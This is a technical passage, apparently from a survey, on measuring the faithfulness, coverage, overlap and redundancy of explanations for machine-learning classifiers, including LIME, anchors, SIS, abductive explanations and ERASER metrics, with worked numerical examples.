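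The MUSE study randomly assigned 33 participants to explanations from MUSE, an ordinary decision set or a Bayesian decision list, all describing the same neural network. Participants answered five questions about how the network would label particular patients. With MUSE, they were 94.5 percent accurate and took 160 seconds on average, compared with 89.2 percent and 231 seconds with the decision set, and 83.7 percent and 369 seconds with the list. If the groups were equal, each gave 55 answers, so MUSE's lead over the decision set amounts to about three answers. The difference in time is more convincing, but it can't be due to much lower overlap, because MUSE and the decision set both had 1 to 2 percent overlap. MUSE's two-level layout is a more plausible reason.

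Another 11 people saw MUSE explanations whose groups matched the features in each question. They answered with 98.3 percent accuracy, and their average time was 78 seconds. In a separate survey, all 12 participants said they would rather use MUSE than LIME for such questions, but Lakkaraju and colleagues did not measure how well people did with LIME. Early trials had suggested that the questions were almost impossible to answer from LIME's explanations, which don't specify the inputs they apply to.

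### Choosing a few explanations to show

LIME gives one explanation per input, and nobody can read thousands of them. SP-LIME picks a small number that together mention the features that matter most, so it works with feature coverage. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of input $i$. The importance of a feature across all inputs is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. For a set $V$ of chosen explanations, the coverage is

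$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j .$$

A feature counts once, however many of the chosen explanations mention it. SP-LIME starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation that raises $c$ the most. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this greedy procedure reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the highest possible coverage for the same number of explanations.

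Take four film reviews whose explanations give a weight of 1 to each of these words:

| Review | Words in the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | *dull*, *plot* |
| 2 | *dull*, *plot* |
| 3 | *dull*, *overlong* |
| 4 | *superb*, *acting* |

The word *dull* has importance $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, *plot* has $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the other three words have 1 each. SP-LIME first picks review 1 or 2, which adds 3.15. The other of the two would then add nothing, review 3 would add 1, and review 4 would add 2. SP-LIME therefore picks review 4 and reaches 5.15 of a possible 6.15.

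The function treats all weights above zero the same, so an explanation with many tiny weights can add a lot of coverage. It also doesn't distinguish between words that counted for the prediction and words that counted against it. Coverage is even harder to measure for images, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

Some evidence suggests that SP-LIME's selection helps people. In one experiment, participants recruited online compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One was more accurate on the usual test data (94.0 against 88.6 percent) but less accurate on newly collected web pages (57.3 against 69.0 percent). Participants saw explanations of six documents, with up to six words each, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. Those who saw SP-LIME's selection chose correctly much more often than those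 who saw a random selection, with 100 participants per condition.

### Anchors: rules with a guaranteed precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, deal with LIME's unclear scope by explaining each prediction with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that nearly fix the prediction, whatever the other features are. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of *not* and *bad*. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class predicted for $x$, and $D$ for a distribution of variants of $x$. An anchor $A$ has

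$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl[\hat{y}(z) = \hat{y}(x)\bigr], \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[z \text{ meets } A\bigr].$$

$D(\cdot \mid A)$ contains only the variants that meet the anchor's conditions. The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds conditions one at a time while keeping the ten best candidates. It tests candidates on sampled variants until the samples show with sufficient confidence that a rule's precision is at least 0.95. It returns the passing rule with the highest coverage.

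The meaning of this coverage depends on $D$. For tables, the variants come from rows of real data, so coverage is close to data coverage. For text, the method makes variants of one sentence by swapping words for similar ones. Coverage is then a share of those variants, which may differ greatly from the share of real reviews that contain *not* and *bad*.

Precision can also be maximized trivially, because a rule that lists every feature of the input is always a valid anchor. Anchors for inputs near the classifier's decision boundary can come close to this. One classifier gave a person a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions.

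Ribeiro and colleagues first compared anchors and LIME with simulated users, who read one explanation and applied it to new cases. A naive user of LIME applies its linear model to every case. The tuned user applies it only when the linear model is confident enough, with the cut-off set on the test data to match the anchors' precision, which no real user could do. The results for boosted decision trees, in percent, were:

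| Dataset | Precision: anchors | Precision: LIME, naive | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: LIME, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Reoffending | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Loans | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |

A typical anchor covers only a small part of the data. A greedy method similar to SP-LIME's, but maximising data coverage, selects ten anchors that together cover about 50 percent of it.

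In a study with 26 students, "coverage" meant the share of cases for which a participant gave a prediction rather than answering "I don't know". After one explanation on the income data, students with an anchor answered 43 percent of cases and got all of those right, while students with a LIME explanation answered 89 percent and got 68 percent of those right. LIME did better on the reoffending data, where both groups were right about 98 percent of the time but LIME users answered 55 percent of cases and anchor users only 25 percent. After a second explanation on that data, LIME users' accuracy fell to 73 percent, while anchor users' was 96 percent. Students were faster with anchors throughout. Anchors seem to make people more cautious and usually more accurate.

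### Comparing real inputs that share an explanation

Rules can also be used to test faithfulness without masking. If the explanation for a model labelling a photograph "savannah" is that the photograph contains a zebra, the model should give other photographs with zebras the same label. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) builds two measures on this idea, both using real inputs.

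Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies has the same prediction, even if that input received a different explanation. (Elsewhere, "sufficiency" usually refers to a masking test.) Both measures are averages over the inputs that occur in practice. For anchors, this sufficiency is the average precision computed on real inputs instead of artificial variants.

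Suppose five reviews contain the word *dull*, and the classifier calls four of them negative. The explanation is "contains *dull*" for three of the negative reviews, "contains *overlong*" for the fourth and "contains *superb*" for the positive one. "Contains *dull*" has perfect consistency, because the three reviews that received it are all negative. Its sufficiency is 4/5, because it applies to all five reviews and four of them are negative.

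Sufficiency is harder to game than consistency. An explainer that gave the explanation "contains *the*" for every positive review and "contains *a*" for every negative one would have perfect consistency, much like the punctuation highlights Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. Its sufficiency would be poor, since most reviews contain both words.

To estimate either measure from $n$ sampled inputs, let $N_i$ be the number of sampled inputs that match the explanation of input $i$, including $i$ itself, and $M_i$ the number of those that also share its prediction. The estimate is

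$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[N_i > 1]\,\frac{M_i - 1}{N_i - 1}.$$

An input whose explanation matches no other input adds 0. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier of film reviews with four ways of choosing words to highlight:

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
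| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three rows are in the expected order. In the last row, the true value of both measures is 1, but no two reviews are identical, so there is nothing in the sample to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that whenever every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful explainer from one that scores 0.5. The number of inputs needed to estimate faithfulness grows with the number of different explanations. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves that served as its own explanation, and so was perfectly faithful, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 inputs.

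Attribution maps hardly ever repeat exactly, so they must be simplified before their consistency can be estimated. SHAP is an attribution method whose scores add up to the classifier's output minus a constant. This guarantees perfect consistency, but its estimated consistency on the income data was 0.02. Keeping only the signs of the top five features raised the estimate to 0.89. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the analyst simplifies the maps.

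The measures also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners, anchors were the most consistent of four methods in one group, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other.

Using only real inputs avoids the strange pictures that masking produces, but it makes features that occur together hard to separate. Snow and wolves always appeared together in the wolf-and-husky classifier's 20 training photographs. If the classifier labels them all correctly, "there is a wolf" and "there is snow" both have a sufficiency of 1 on them, even though the classifier relied on the snow. Only photographs with one feature but not the other, such as a husky in snow, can show which explanation is right. An explanation with high sufficiency predicts the classifier's behaviour on the population tested, but it may not identify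 what the classifier relies on.

### Rules that agree and rules that conflict

Overlap scores usually count a shared data point the same way whether the rules covering it agree or conflict. In the loan example, suppose rules A and B predict "approve" and C predicts "deny". Only application 7 then gets conflicting predictions. If A instead predicts "deny" and the other two predict "approve", only applications 4 and 5 do. Fraction Overlap is 0.1 in both cases. The objective for learning decision sets has separate terms for overlap within a class and between classes, but the reported score combines them.

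In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) distinguish positive overlap, where rules predict the same class, from negative overlap, where they predict different classes. They prove that if a rule built from exact feature values applies to an input and has no negative overlap with any other rule, its features guarantee the prediction. With negative overlap, unlike positive overlap, the tie-breaking procedure may overrule the rule, so a reader can't rely on the rule alone.

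They then looked for conflicting rules in decision sets from existing tools. On average, 50 percent of the pairs of rules with different predictions conflicted in sets from the Orange toolkit, and 99 percent in sets from Boomer. Boomer's figure is unsurprising because the tool is designed to combine many overlapping rules into an accurate prediction.

Anchors can also conflict with each other. Ribeiro and colleagues had considered this possible but unlikely, because anchors have high precision and their selection procedure favours low overlap. Siala and colleagues repeated the original set-up on the three datasets with four kinds of classifier. They found conflicts in all twelve combinations of dataset and classifier, in 0.25 to 9.38 percent of the pairs with different predictions. For boosted trees on the income data, 565 anchors produced 3,195 conflicting pairs.

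These figures overstate how often a user would encounter a conflict. Siala and colleagues count a pair of rules as conflicting if any logically possible input satisfies both, even if no such input occurs in the data. They also compared all the anchors for the validation data, not a small selection. Still, a user who collects anchors one by one can't assume that they are consistent with each other.

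Even when overlapping rules agree, they can make a prediction harder to trace. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) points out that in models that add up the contributions of all the rules that apply, the number of rules applying at once determines how much work tracing takes. But avoiding overlap can make rules longer. On a medical dataset, the method of Zhang and Gionis left only 81 records under more than one rule, compared with 1,695 for CN2, but its rules averaged 9.3 conditions and CN2's averaged 3.9. It therefore makes sense to penalise conflicts heavily and agreeing overlap lightly, and to report the two separately.

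### Cases left to the default rule

A rule set can have few conflicts and high accuracy because its rules seldom apply. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decision-set algorithm's rules covered 35 percent of the test data on average across twelve datasets, ranging from 6 to 89 percent. RIPPER, an older algorithm, averaged 31 percent. On the income data, the decision set was right 81 percent of the time, but its rules covered only 6 percent of people. The other 94 percent received the default label, which gives no reason for the decision.

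This is far from the 13 percent uncovered in the original paper. The difference may come from tuning, since the original experiments rejected settings that left more than 15 percent of the data uncovered, and Antony and colleagues mention no such limit. The algorithm evidently does not ensure high coverage unless the user requires it.

The best of their own algorithms covers 97 percent on average, with an accuracy of 0.85 compared with 0.82 for decision sets. It repeatedly adds the rule with the largest cover and discards any remaining rule that shares more than a set percentage of its points with the one just added. That threshold was between 40 and 80 percent, which is permissive, and the results do not include the overlap that remained. Antony and colleagues also divide the overlap by the rule's own cover instead of the whole dataset. In the loan example, rule A shares 40 percent of its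 applications with B, and B shares 50 percent of its applications with A, but only 20 percent of all applications are covered by both. Overlap figures from papers with different denominators can't be compared.

A long list of rules can also have high total coverage even though nobody will read all of it. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which uses rules to explain a classifier of items in a network, therefore reports how much the ten broadest rules cover. On three networks of scientific papers linked by citations, its top ten rules covered 80, 86 and 99 percent of the items, while those of an earlier method covered 35, 20 and 53 percent. The same measure works for explanations in terms of concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) finds that ten or fewer such explanations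 can cover every image.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes rules shaped as boxes, each defined by ranges of values for a few features. Boxes on the same features do not overlap. When a new input falls into no box, the procedure treats the explanation as incomplete and updates the rules instead of assigning a default label.

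## Redundancy among the parts of a single input

Rules are redundant when they cover the same data points. Within a single input, redundancy can mean either that an explanation contains unnecessary parts or that the input contains several independent reasons for the same decision.

The bird photograph shows both kinds of redundancy. The explanation {head, branch} is redundant because dropping the branch changes nothing, which is a fault of the explanation. The photograph itself also contains redundancy, because the head alone is enough for the classifier to label it a bird, and so are the wing and tail together. An explanation that names only the head omits this second kind.

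An explanation can also be redundant because it merges separate reasons. For example, every region in {head, wing, tail} matters to the classifier, but it would still predict "bird" from the head alone or from the wing and tail together. Listing {head} and {wing, tail} as two explanations would be better.

### Irreducible and smallest selections

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "bird" when $f(x) \geq 0.8$. A selection $S$ is sufficient if $f(x_S) \geq 0.8$. A minimal sufficient subset is a sufficient selection that contains no smaller sufficient selection. The bird photograph has exactly two, {head} and {wing, tail}, each with $f(x_S) = 0.90$.

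A sufficient selection is "minimal" here if it contains nothing superfluous, even if a smaller sufficient selection exists. For example, {wing, tail} is minimal because neither region is sufficient alone, although {head} is sufficient and smaller. Many papers call this kind of selection subset-minimal, and call a selection cardinality-minimal if no sufficient selection has fewer features.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the usual way to find a subset-minimal selection. The method starts with all the features and tries to drop each one in turn, keeping a feature only if the rest are not sufficient without it. The result depends on the order. Trying to drop the head first leaves {wing, tail}, while trying the wing first leaves {head}.

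Finding the smallest selection is much harder. Bassan and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for neural networks even with one fixed masking value, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also prove that guaranteeing a rough approximation is hard, even if, with 1,000 features, the selection may be up to 933 times the minimum size. They note that these results concern the worst case and don't directly limit how fast approximate methods run in practice.

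Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, measure how much of a selection is superfluous. They delete parts at random, favouring those with low scores, until the selection is no longer sufficient, and average the share deleted over 100 runs. Suppose we delete one bird region at a time with equal chances and count only the deletions that leave the selection sufficient. Then {wing, tail} scores 0, {head, branch}, which includes an irrelevant region, scores 25 percent, and {head, wing, tail}, which merges two reasons, scores 44 percent. A high score can therefore mean either that the selection contains irrelevant parts or that it contains more than one reason.

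### One masking value or every possible value

The definition of sufficiency above uses one fixed value for each masked feature. There is a stricter version that must hold whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define an abductive explanation as a subset-minimal selection $S$ for which

$$\hat{y}(z) = \hat{y}(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S .$$

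As before, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class.

Suppose a classifier calls the review "The acting is superb" positive. If it still does so when the other words are blank, {*superb*} is sufficient for that masking value. But {*superb*} is not an abductive explanation, because replacing *is* with *isn't* would make the review negative. An abductive explanation would have to include *is*, and perhaps other words.

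For the bird classifier, the two definitions agree. Each region is either visible or masked, and masking a region never raises the probability, so masking all the other regions is already the worst case. Real features have many more possible values, and checking them all requires a program that can prove none of them changes the class. Some methods therefore check only inputs close to the original. Anchors instead require only that the prediction hold with high probability.

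Minimality is easier to check under the strict definition, which requires a sufficient selection to guarantee the class for every value of the other features. Adding features to such a selection keeps it sufficient. Trying to drop features one at a time therefore leaves a selection that contains no smaller sufficient selection. With a fixed masking value, the same procedure can leave a selection that still contains a smaller sufficient one.

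A contrastive explanation is instead a subset-minimal set of features that can be changed, with all others held fixed, to give a different class. For the bird photograph, the contrastive explanations are {head, wing} and {head, tail}. Changing the head alone is not enough, because the wing and tail still give 0.95 with the sky visible.

Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation, because changing the decision means breaking every reason for it. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that do this, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. A complete list of one kind therefore determines the other. For example, we could work out {head} and {wing, tail} from {head, wing} and {head, tail} without running the classifier again.

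A contrastive explanation shows only that some change to its features would change the class. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, the class is 1 if $x_3 = 1$ or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and the input is (1, 0, 0). The contrastive explanations are $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$. Setting $x_3$ to 1 changes the class whatever the other features are, but setting $x_2$ to 1 changes it only if $x_1$ stays at 1. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose another type of explanation, which gives the new values and lists the features that must stay the same.

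### The sufficient input subsets algorithm

Carter and colleagues designed an algorithm, usually called SIS, that looks for several separate reasons in one input. It uses a fixed masking value and a threshold $\tau$, and works as follows:

1. Start with all the features visible. Try masking each one, and mask the one whose loss leaves $f$ highest. Repeat until every feature is masked, recording the order.
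2. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until $f$ reaches $\tau$. The restored features form a sufficient subset.
3. Return to the original input and mask that subset. If $f$ is still at least $\tau$, repeat steps 1 and 2 with the remaining features.
4. Stop when $f$ falls below $\tau$.

In the bird photograph with $\tau = 0.8$, masking the head, wing, tail, branch or border first would leave the probability at 0.95, so the algorithm needs a way to break ties. If it masks the head first, step 1 can go like this:

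| Region masked | Regions still visible | Probability of "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Wing, tail, sky, branch, border | 0.95 |
| Branch | Wing, tail, sky, border | 0.95 |
| Border | Wing, tail, sky | 0.95 |
| Sky | Wing, tail | 0.90 |
| Wing | Tail | 0.05 |
| Tail | None | 0.05 |

In step 2, restoring the tail gives 0.05 and adding the wing gives 0.90, so the first subset is {wing, tail}. With those two regions masked, the rest of the photograph still gives 0.95, and the second round finds {head}. The remaining sky, branch and border give only 0.10, so the algorithm stops.

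If it had masked the wing or tail before the head, it would have found {head} first and {wing, tail} second. With random tie-breaking, {head} comes first two times out of three, so the order of the subsets doesn't show which reason matters more.

Working backwards tests each region while the regions it depends on are still visible. The alternative is to start from the fully masked photograph and repeatedly add whichever region raises the probability most. Once the head has been removed, neither the wing nor the tail has any effect alone, so this method would add the sky first. The final selection would then contain the wing, the tail and the sky, although the sky isn't needed. Carter and colleagues also continue masking to the end, even after the probability falls below the threshold, because it can rise again later.

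The method has two proven guarantees. First, dropping any single feature from a subset lowers $f$ below $\tau$, and the subset is the smallest sufficient one among those considered in that round's backward selection. Second, masking all the subsets together lowers $f$ below $\tau$, so the features outside them are not enough for the decision.

The guarantee about single features doesn't ensure that a subset is minimal, because dropping two features at once may work when dropping either one doesn't. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" for parts of the review "good, not bad":

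| Visible words | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| *good*, *not*, *bad* | 0.90 |
| *not*, *bad* | 0.70 |
| *good*, *bad* | 0.50 |
| *good*, *not* | 0.30 |
| *good* | 0.85 |
| *not* | 0.40 |
| *bad* | 0.10 |

With $\tau = 0.8$, the algorithm masks *good* first, because that leaves the highest probability, and then *bad*. When it restores the words, it reaches the threshold only with all three. Dropping any one of them takes the probability below 0.8, but *good* alone gives 0.85, and the algorithm never tests that subset.

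The number of classifier runs needed to find each subset grows with the square of the number of features. Six regions take 21 runs in the first round, but the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph would take about 1.3 billion. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses a faster version of the algorithm for large photographs, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of many pixels at once. The subsets it finds are still sufficient but may be larger than those of the original algorithm.

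### Reasons that share a feature

SIS never uses a feature in more than one subset. If we raise the bird threshold to 0.92, the minimal sufficient subsets are {head, sky} and {wing, tail, sky}, each with a probability of 0.95. Once the algorithm finds one of them, it can't use the sky again, and the remaining regions reach a probability of at most 0.90. It therefore stops, and the user sees only one of the two subsets, chosen by tie-breaking.

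Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives an example with the beer review "Tastes good, refreshing". A hypothetical model scores the taste by linking words such as *good* to the nearest aspect of the beer. Either {*Tastes*, *good*} or {*Tastes*, *refreshing*} is enough for its score of 0.6. SIS returns only one of them because *Tastes* can't appear in both.

Carter and colleagues require that the subsets share no features, so that the search is feasible and the list is short enough to read. This is a reasonable choice for a reader, but the list can leave out most of the minimal sufficient subsets. For example, if a decision needs any 10 of 20 features, there are 184,756 such subsets, and at most two of them can be disjoint.

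An attribution map doesn't solve this problem, since it gives each feature one score and doesn't show which features work together. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, average the effect of revealing a feature over every possible order of revealing all the features. For the bird photograph, they are about 0.57 for the head, 0.14 each for the wing and tail, and 0.05 for the sky. A reader can't tell from these scores that the wing and tail together can replace the head.

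Even a complete list of minimal sufficient subsets can omit features that the model used. Camburu describes a model that adds up its scores for each aspect of a beer. If a review describes an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, the smell and taste scores cancel out, and {*amazing*, *appearance*} is sufficient alone. The explanation then omits the smell and taste, although the model took both into account.

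Masking can also create reasons that played no part in the original decision. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the model uses only the first *amazing* to score the taste. But if we mask everything except *Tastes* and the second *amazing*, the model links those two words and gives the same score. The pair therefore counts as a minimal sufficient subset, even though the model links the second *amazing* to the smell when given the full review.

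### How many separate reasons a prediction has

Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, count the disjoint sufficient subsets in a photograph, which they call minimal sufficient views. Each view must preserve the predicted class, but the probability of that class doesn't have to meet a threshold. To save time, their algorithm divides the visible area into pieces, usually 16, and removes the piece that changes the probability least. It then divides what is left into smaller pieces and continues until removing any piece would change the class. The views are therefore only approximately minimal.

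They found six views in one photograph of an Egyptian cat, including one with the right eye and the stripes on the face, one with the left ear, and one with the stripes on the body. They then used the ResNet-101 network to count views in all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, and compared the counts with the network's accuracy.

| Number of views | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% |
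| 2 | 80.8% |
| 3 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 90.5% |
| 10 or more | 93.7% |

Predictions tend to be more reliable when the input is redundant, and the largest difference in reliability is between one view and two. Counting views doesn't require the correct labels, so a count of one could be used to flag a prediction that may be wrong. Kawano and colleagues also found that networks with more views per photograph on average tended to be more accurate, and they suggested using the average count to choose between networks when no labels are available.

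This doesn't show that having several reasons causes the higher accuracy. A network that strongly prefers one class usually keeps predicting it when much of the photograph is missing, so the number of views may partly measure confidence. The count also depends on the order in which the search finds them. Suppose the sufficient pairs among four regions are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. A search that finds {2, 3} first reports one view, while a search that finds {1, 2} first reports two.

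### Many explanations for one image, few for a whole group

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues allow reasons to overlap and try to list as many as possible. Their features are 150 to 300 named concepts, which they erase from the network's internal representation of an image. A single concept, such as "forest", may be enough for the network to recognise a deer. They group images by "behaviour", such as all the deer that a network labels correctly or all the trucks that it gets wrong.

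The number of explanations found depends heavily on the search method. For correctly labelled cats, one method found an average of 63 abductive explanations per image, and another found 714. For lakes mislabelled as pasture, the average reached about 10,000. The paper's summary mentions thousands of explanations per image, but most of the averages it reports are in the tens or hundreds.

An explanation covers an image if it is one of that image's minimal explanations, so even an image with hundreds of them needs only one on the list. This helps explain why a list of ten or fewer could cover every image for most of the behaviours studied. Such a list is useful to an analyst who wants a short description, but the network may have more reasons than the list includes.

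An explanation can cover many images and still not make sense. For one network, {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} was among the five explanations that covered the most ship images. The network may respond to something odd in these images, or the concept labelled "sausage" may not match what people mean by the word.

By definition, an abductive explanation must preserve the class for every combination of the other concepts, but with 200 concepts there are far too many combinations to test. The algorithms therefore erase all the other concepts at once and run a single test. This assumes that the network is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. The assumption can fail with words like "good, not bad", where *good* alone scores above the threshold but restoring *not* brings the score well below it.

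Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to the explanations with the widest coverage. The class stayed the same in 52.5 to 99.1 percent of the checks, depending on the behaviour, and in fewer than 76 percent for five of the eight behaviours with results. They regard this as probabilistic support for the assumption. The support is weak at the lower end, where it seems safer to treat the explanations as sufficient only when all other concepts are absent.

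Their minimal contrastive explanations don't need the assumption. If erasing only some of the concepts in a set changes the class, those concepts form a smaller contrastive explanation, so the set is not minimal. For a minimal set, it is therefore enough to test erasing the whole set.

### Comparing two selections

When two methods select different parts of the same input, we can measure how much the selections overlap. For selections $A$ and $B$, the two usual measures are

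$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) and Dice are both 0 when the selections share nothing and 1 when they are identical, and Dice is higher in between. At the threshold of 0.92, the two reasons for "bird" were {head, sky} and {wing, tail, sky}. They share one region out of four, so their IoU is 0.25 and their Dice score is $2/(2+3) = 0.4$. At the threshold of 0.8, the reasons were {head} and {wing, tail}, which share no regions, so both scores are 0.

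Two methods can select entirely different parts of an input and both be correct, so low overlap does not by itself show that either is wrong. Overlap scores also depend on the size of the selections. Two random selections that each cover 10 percent of a photograph have a Dice score of about 0.1 on average, while two that each cover half have a score of about 0.5.

Chanchal and colleagues used Dice to study how much a selection depends on the masking value. They searched for minimal sufficient sets of pixels in photographs from three datasets, using three networks and four masking values: zero and the minimum, maximum and average pixel values. They also searched without masking the photograph, by switching off the parts of the network that process the area they would otherwise have masked.

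Selections found with different masking values had Dice scores of 0.56 to 0.78. For a single pair of selections, this corresponds to an IoU of 0.39 to 0.64, so changing the masking value, for example from black to grey, can change a large part of the explanation. These selections overlapped much less with those found without masking, with maximum scores between 0.2 and 0.47.

The paper's detailed results vary more than these ranges suggest. Across 27 combinations of network, dataset and search method, the average Dice score ran from 0.31 to 0.82 between selections found with different masking values, and from 0.05 to 0.69 between selections found with and without masking. In every combination, though, the selections found with different masking values agreed more with each other than with those found without masking.

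Part of the gap comes from the selections' different sizes. For one network on ImageNet, the selections found without masking covered 11 percent of the photograph on average, compared with 3.5 to 6 percent for those found with masking. Even if the smaller selection always lay entirely inside the larger one, the Dice score would be only 0.48 to 0.70. The average was 0.23, so the selections also differed in location.

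Dice can't show whether a new masking value has revealed another genuine reason or created a false one. In a photograph of an ibex, all four masking values produced selections that contained no part of the animal, yet the network still labelled them "ibex". The selection found without masking did include part of the animal. A person would find that selection more plausible, but the network might have relied on the background.

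## Keeping or removing the selected parts and re-testing the classifier

Overlap scores compare selections with each other, so they can't show whether the network in the ibex example relied on the animal or on the background. To test that, we have to run the classifier again. We can mask everything outside the selection and check whether the classifier still makes the same prediction, or mask the selection and check whether the prediction weakens.

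### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For text classifiers, the usual versions of these two tests come from the ERASER benchmark. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = f(x) - f(x_S), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\bar{S}}).$$

The sufficiency gap is how much the classifier's probability drops when only the selected parts are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much it drops when they are removed, so higher is better. Either can be negative, which means that masking made the classifier more confident. In the ERASER tables, the gap is called "sufficiency", so lower is still better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sign, so higher sufficiency is better there.

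The six-region bird photograph gives these scores:

| Selection | Probability with the selection alone | Sufficiency gap | Probability without the selection | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Wing, tail | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Head, wing | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Head, wing, tail | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Sky | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
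| All six regions | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The head alone is enough to justify the decision, but removing it doesn't change the classifier's output because the wing and tail still support the same decision. The head's comprehensiveness is therefore 0, which is lower than the sky's. Removal tests give low scores to correct but partial explanations whenever the input contains redundant evidence. Such redundancy is probably common in photographs, since Kawano and colleagues found some with ten or more separate views that each preserved the network's prediction.

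The selection {head, wing} is one of the photograph's contrastive explanations, so it scores exactly as well as {head, wing, tail}. Comprehensiveness doesn't measure whether a selection contains any complete reason. The whole input again has the best scores, so a fair comparison needs selections of the same size.

To score an attribution map, ERASER makes selections from the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) and averages the results. LIME's lead over attention weights in the earlier deletion results was a lead in comprehensiveness. The sufficiency gaps give a different picture:

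| Scores from | Film reviews: sufficiency gap | Sentence pairs: sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.097 | 0.583 |
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention weights did almost as well as LIME. On sentence pairs, they did worse than random scores, even though deleting their top words had hurt the prediction slightly more than deleting random words. The two tests can therefore produce conflicting results about whether an explanation is better than chance. The sentence pairs average 16 tokens, so four of the five selections keep about three tokens or fewer. With so little text, it is hard to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which helps explain why even LIME's gap is large.

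On a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's gap was −0.079, so on average the classifier was more confident with only the words LIME selected than with the full passage. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence against the answer, or the classifier may respond oddly to fragments of text. The score doesn't show which is true.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* reports that passages people marked as evidence do not necessarily do well on these tests either. This is a problem for benchmarks that measure both agreement with people and faithfulness, because improving an explanation's score on one can lower its score on the other.

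A good average score can also hide features that counted against the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) remove the feature with the largest absolute score. The prediction's probability should fall if that score was positive and rise if it was negative. Most of the nine explanation methods tested often failed. Raw attention weights did worst, which makes sense because they are never negative and so can't mark a feature as opposing the prediction. Liu and colleagues found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not detect these failures. Both tests mask many features together and average over inputs, so a few opposing features may have little effect on the result.

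### Matching the classifier's label

Instead of measuring the change in probability, we can check whether the classifier still gives the same label. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, call the result post-hoc accuracy. Their method, L2X, trains a second network to pick $k$ features from each input so that the picks carry as much information as possible about the classifier's output. They then set all the other features to zero, run the original classifier and compute

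$$\text{post-hoc accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(x^{(i)}_{S_i}) = \hat{y}(x^{(i)})\bigr],$$

where $S_i$ is the selection for input $x^{(i)}$.

Given only ten words selected by L2X from each film review, which averaged 231 words, the classifier repeated its original label more than 90 percent of the time. A different classifier did so about 85 percent of the time with a single selected sentence. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, the label matched 95.8 percent of the time with four of the 49 patches. All these tasks have two classes, so a selection with no useful information could still match the original label about half the time. L2X's selector also sees the whole input, so its selections could leak the label.

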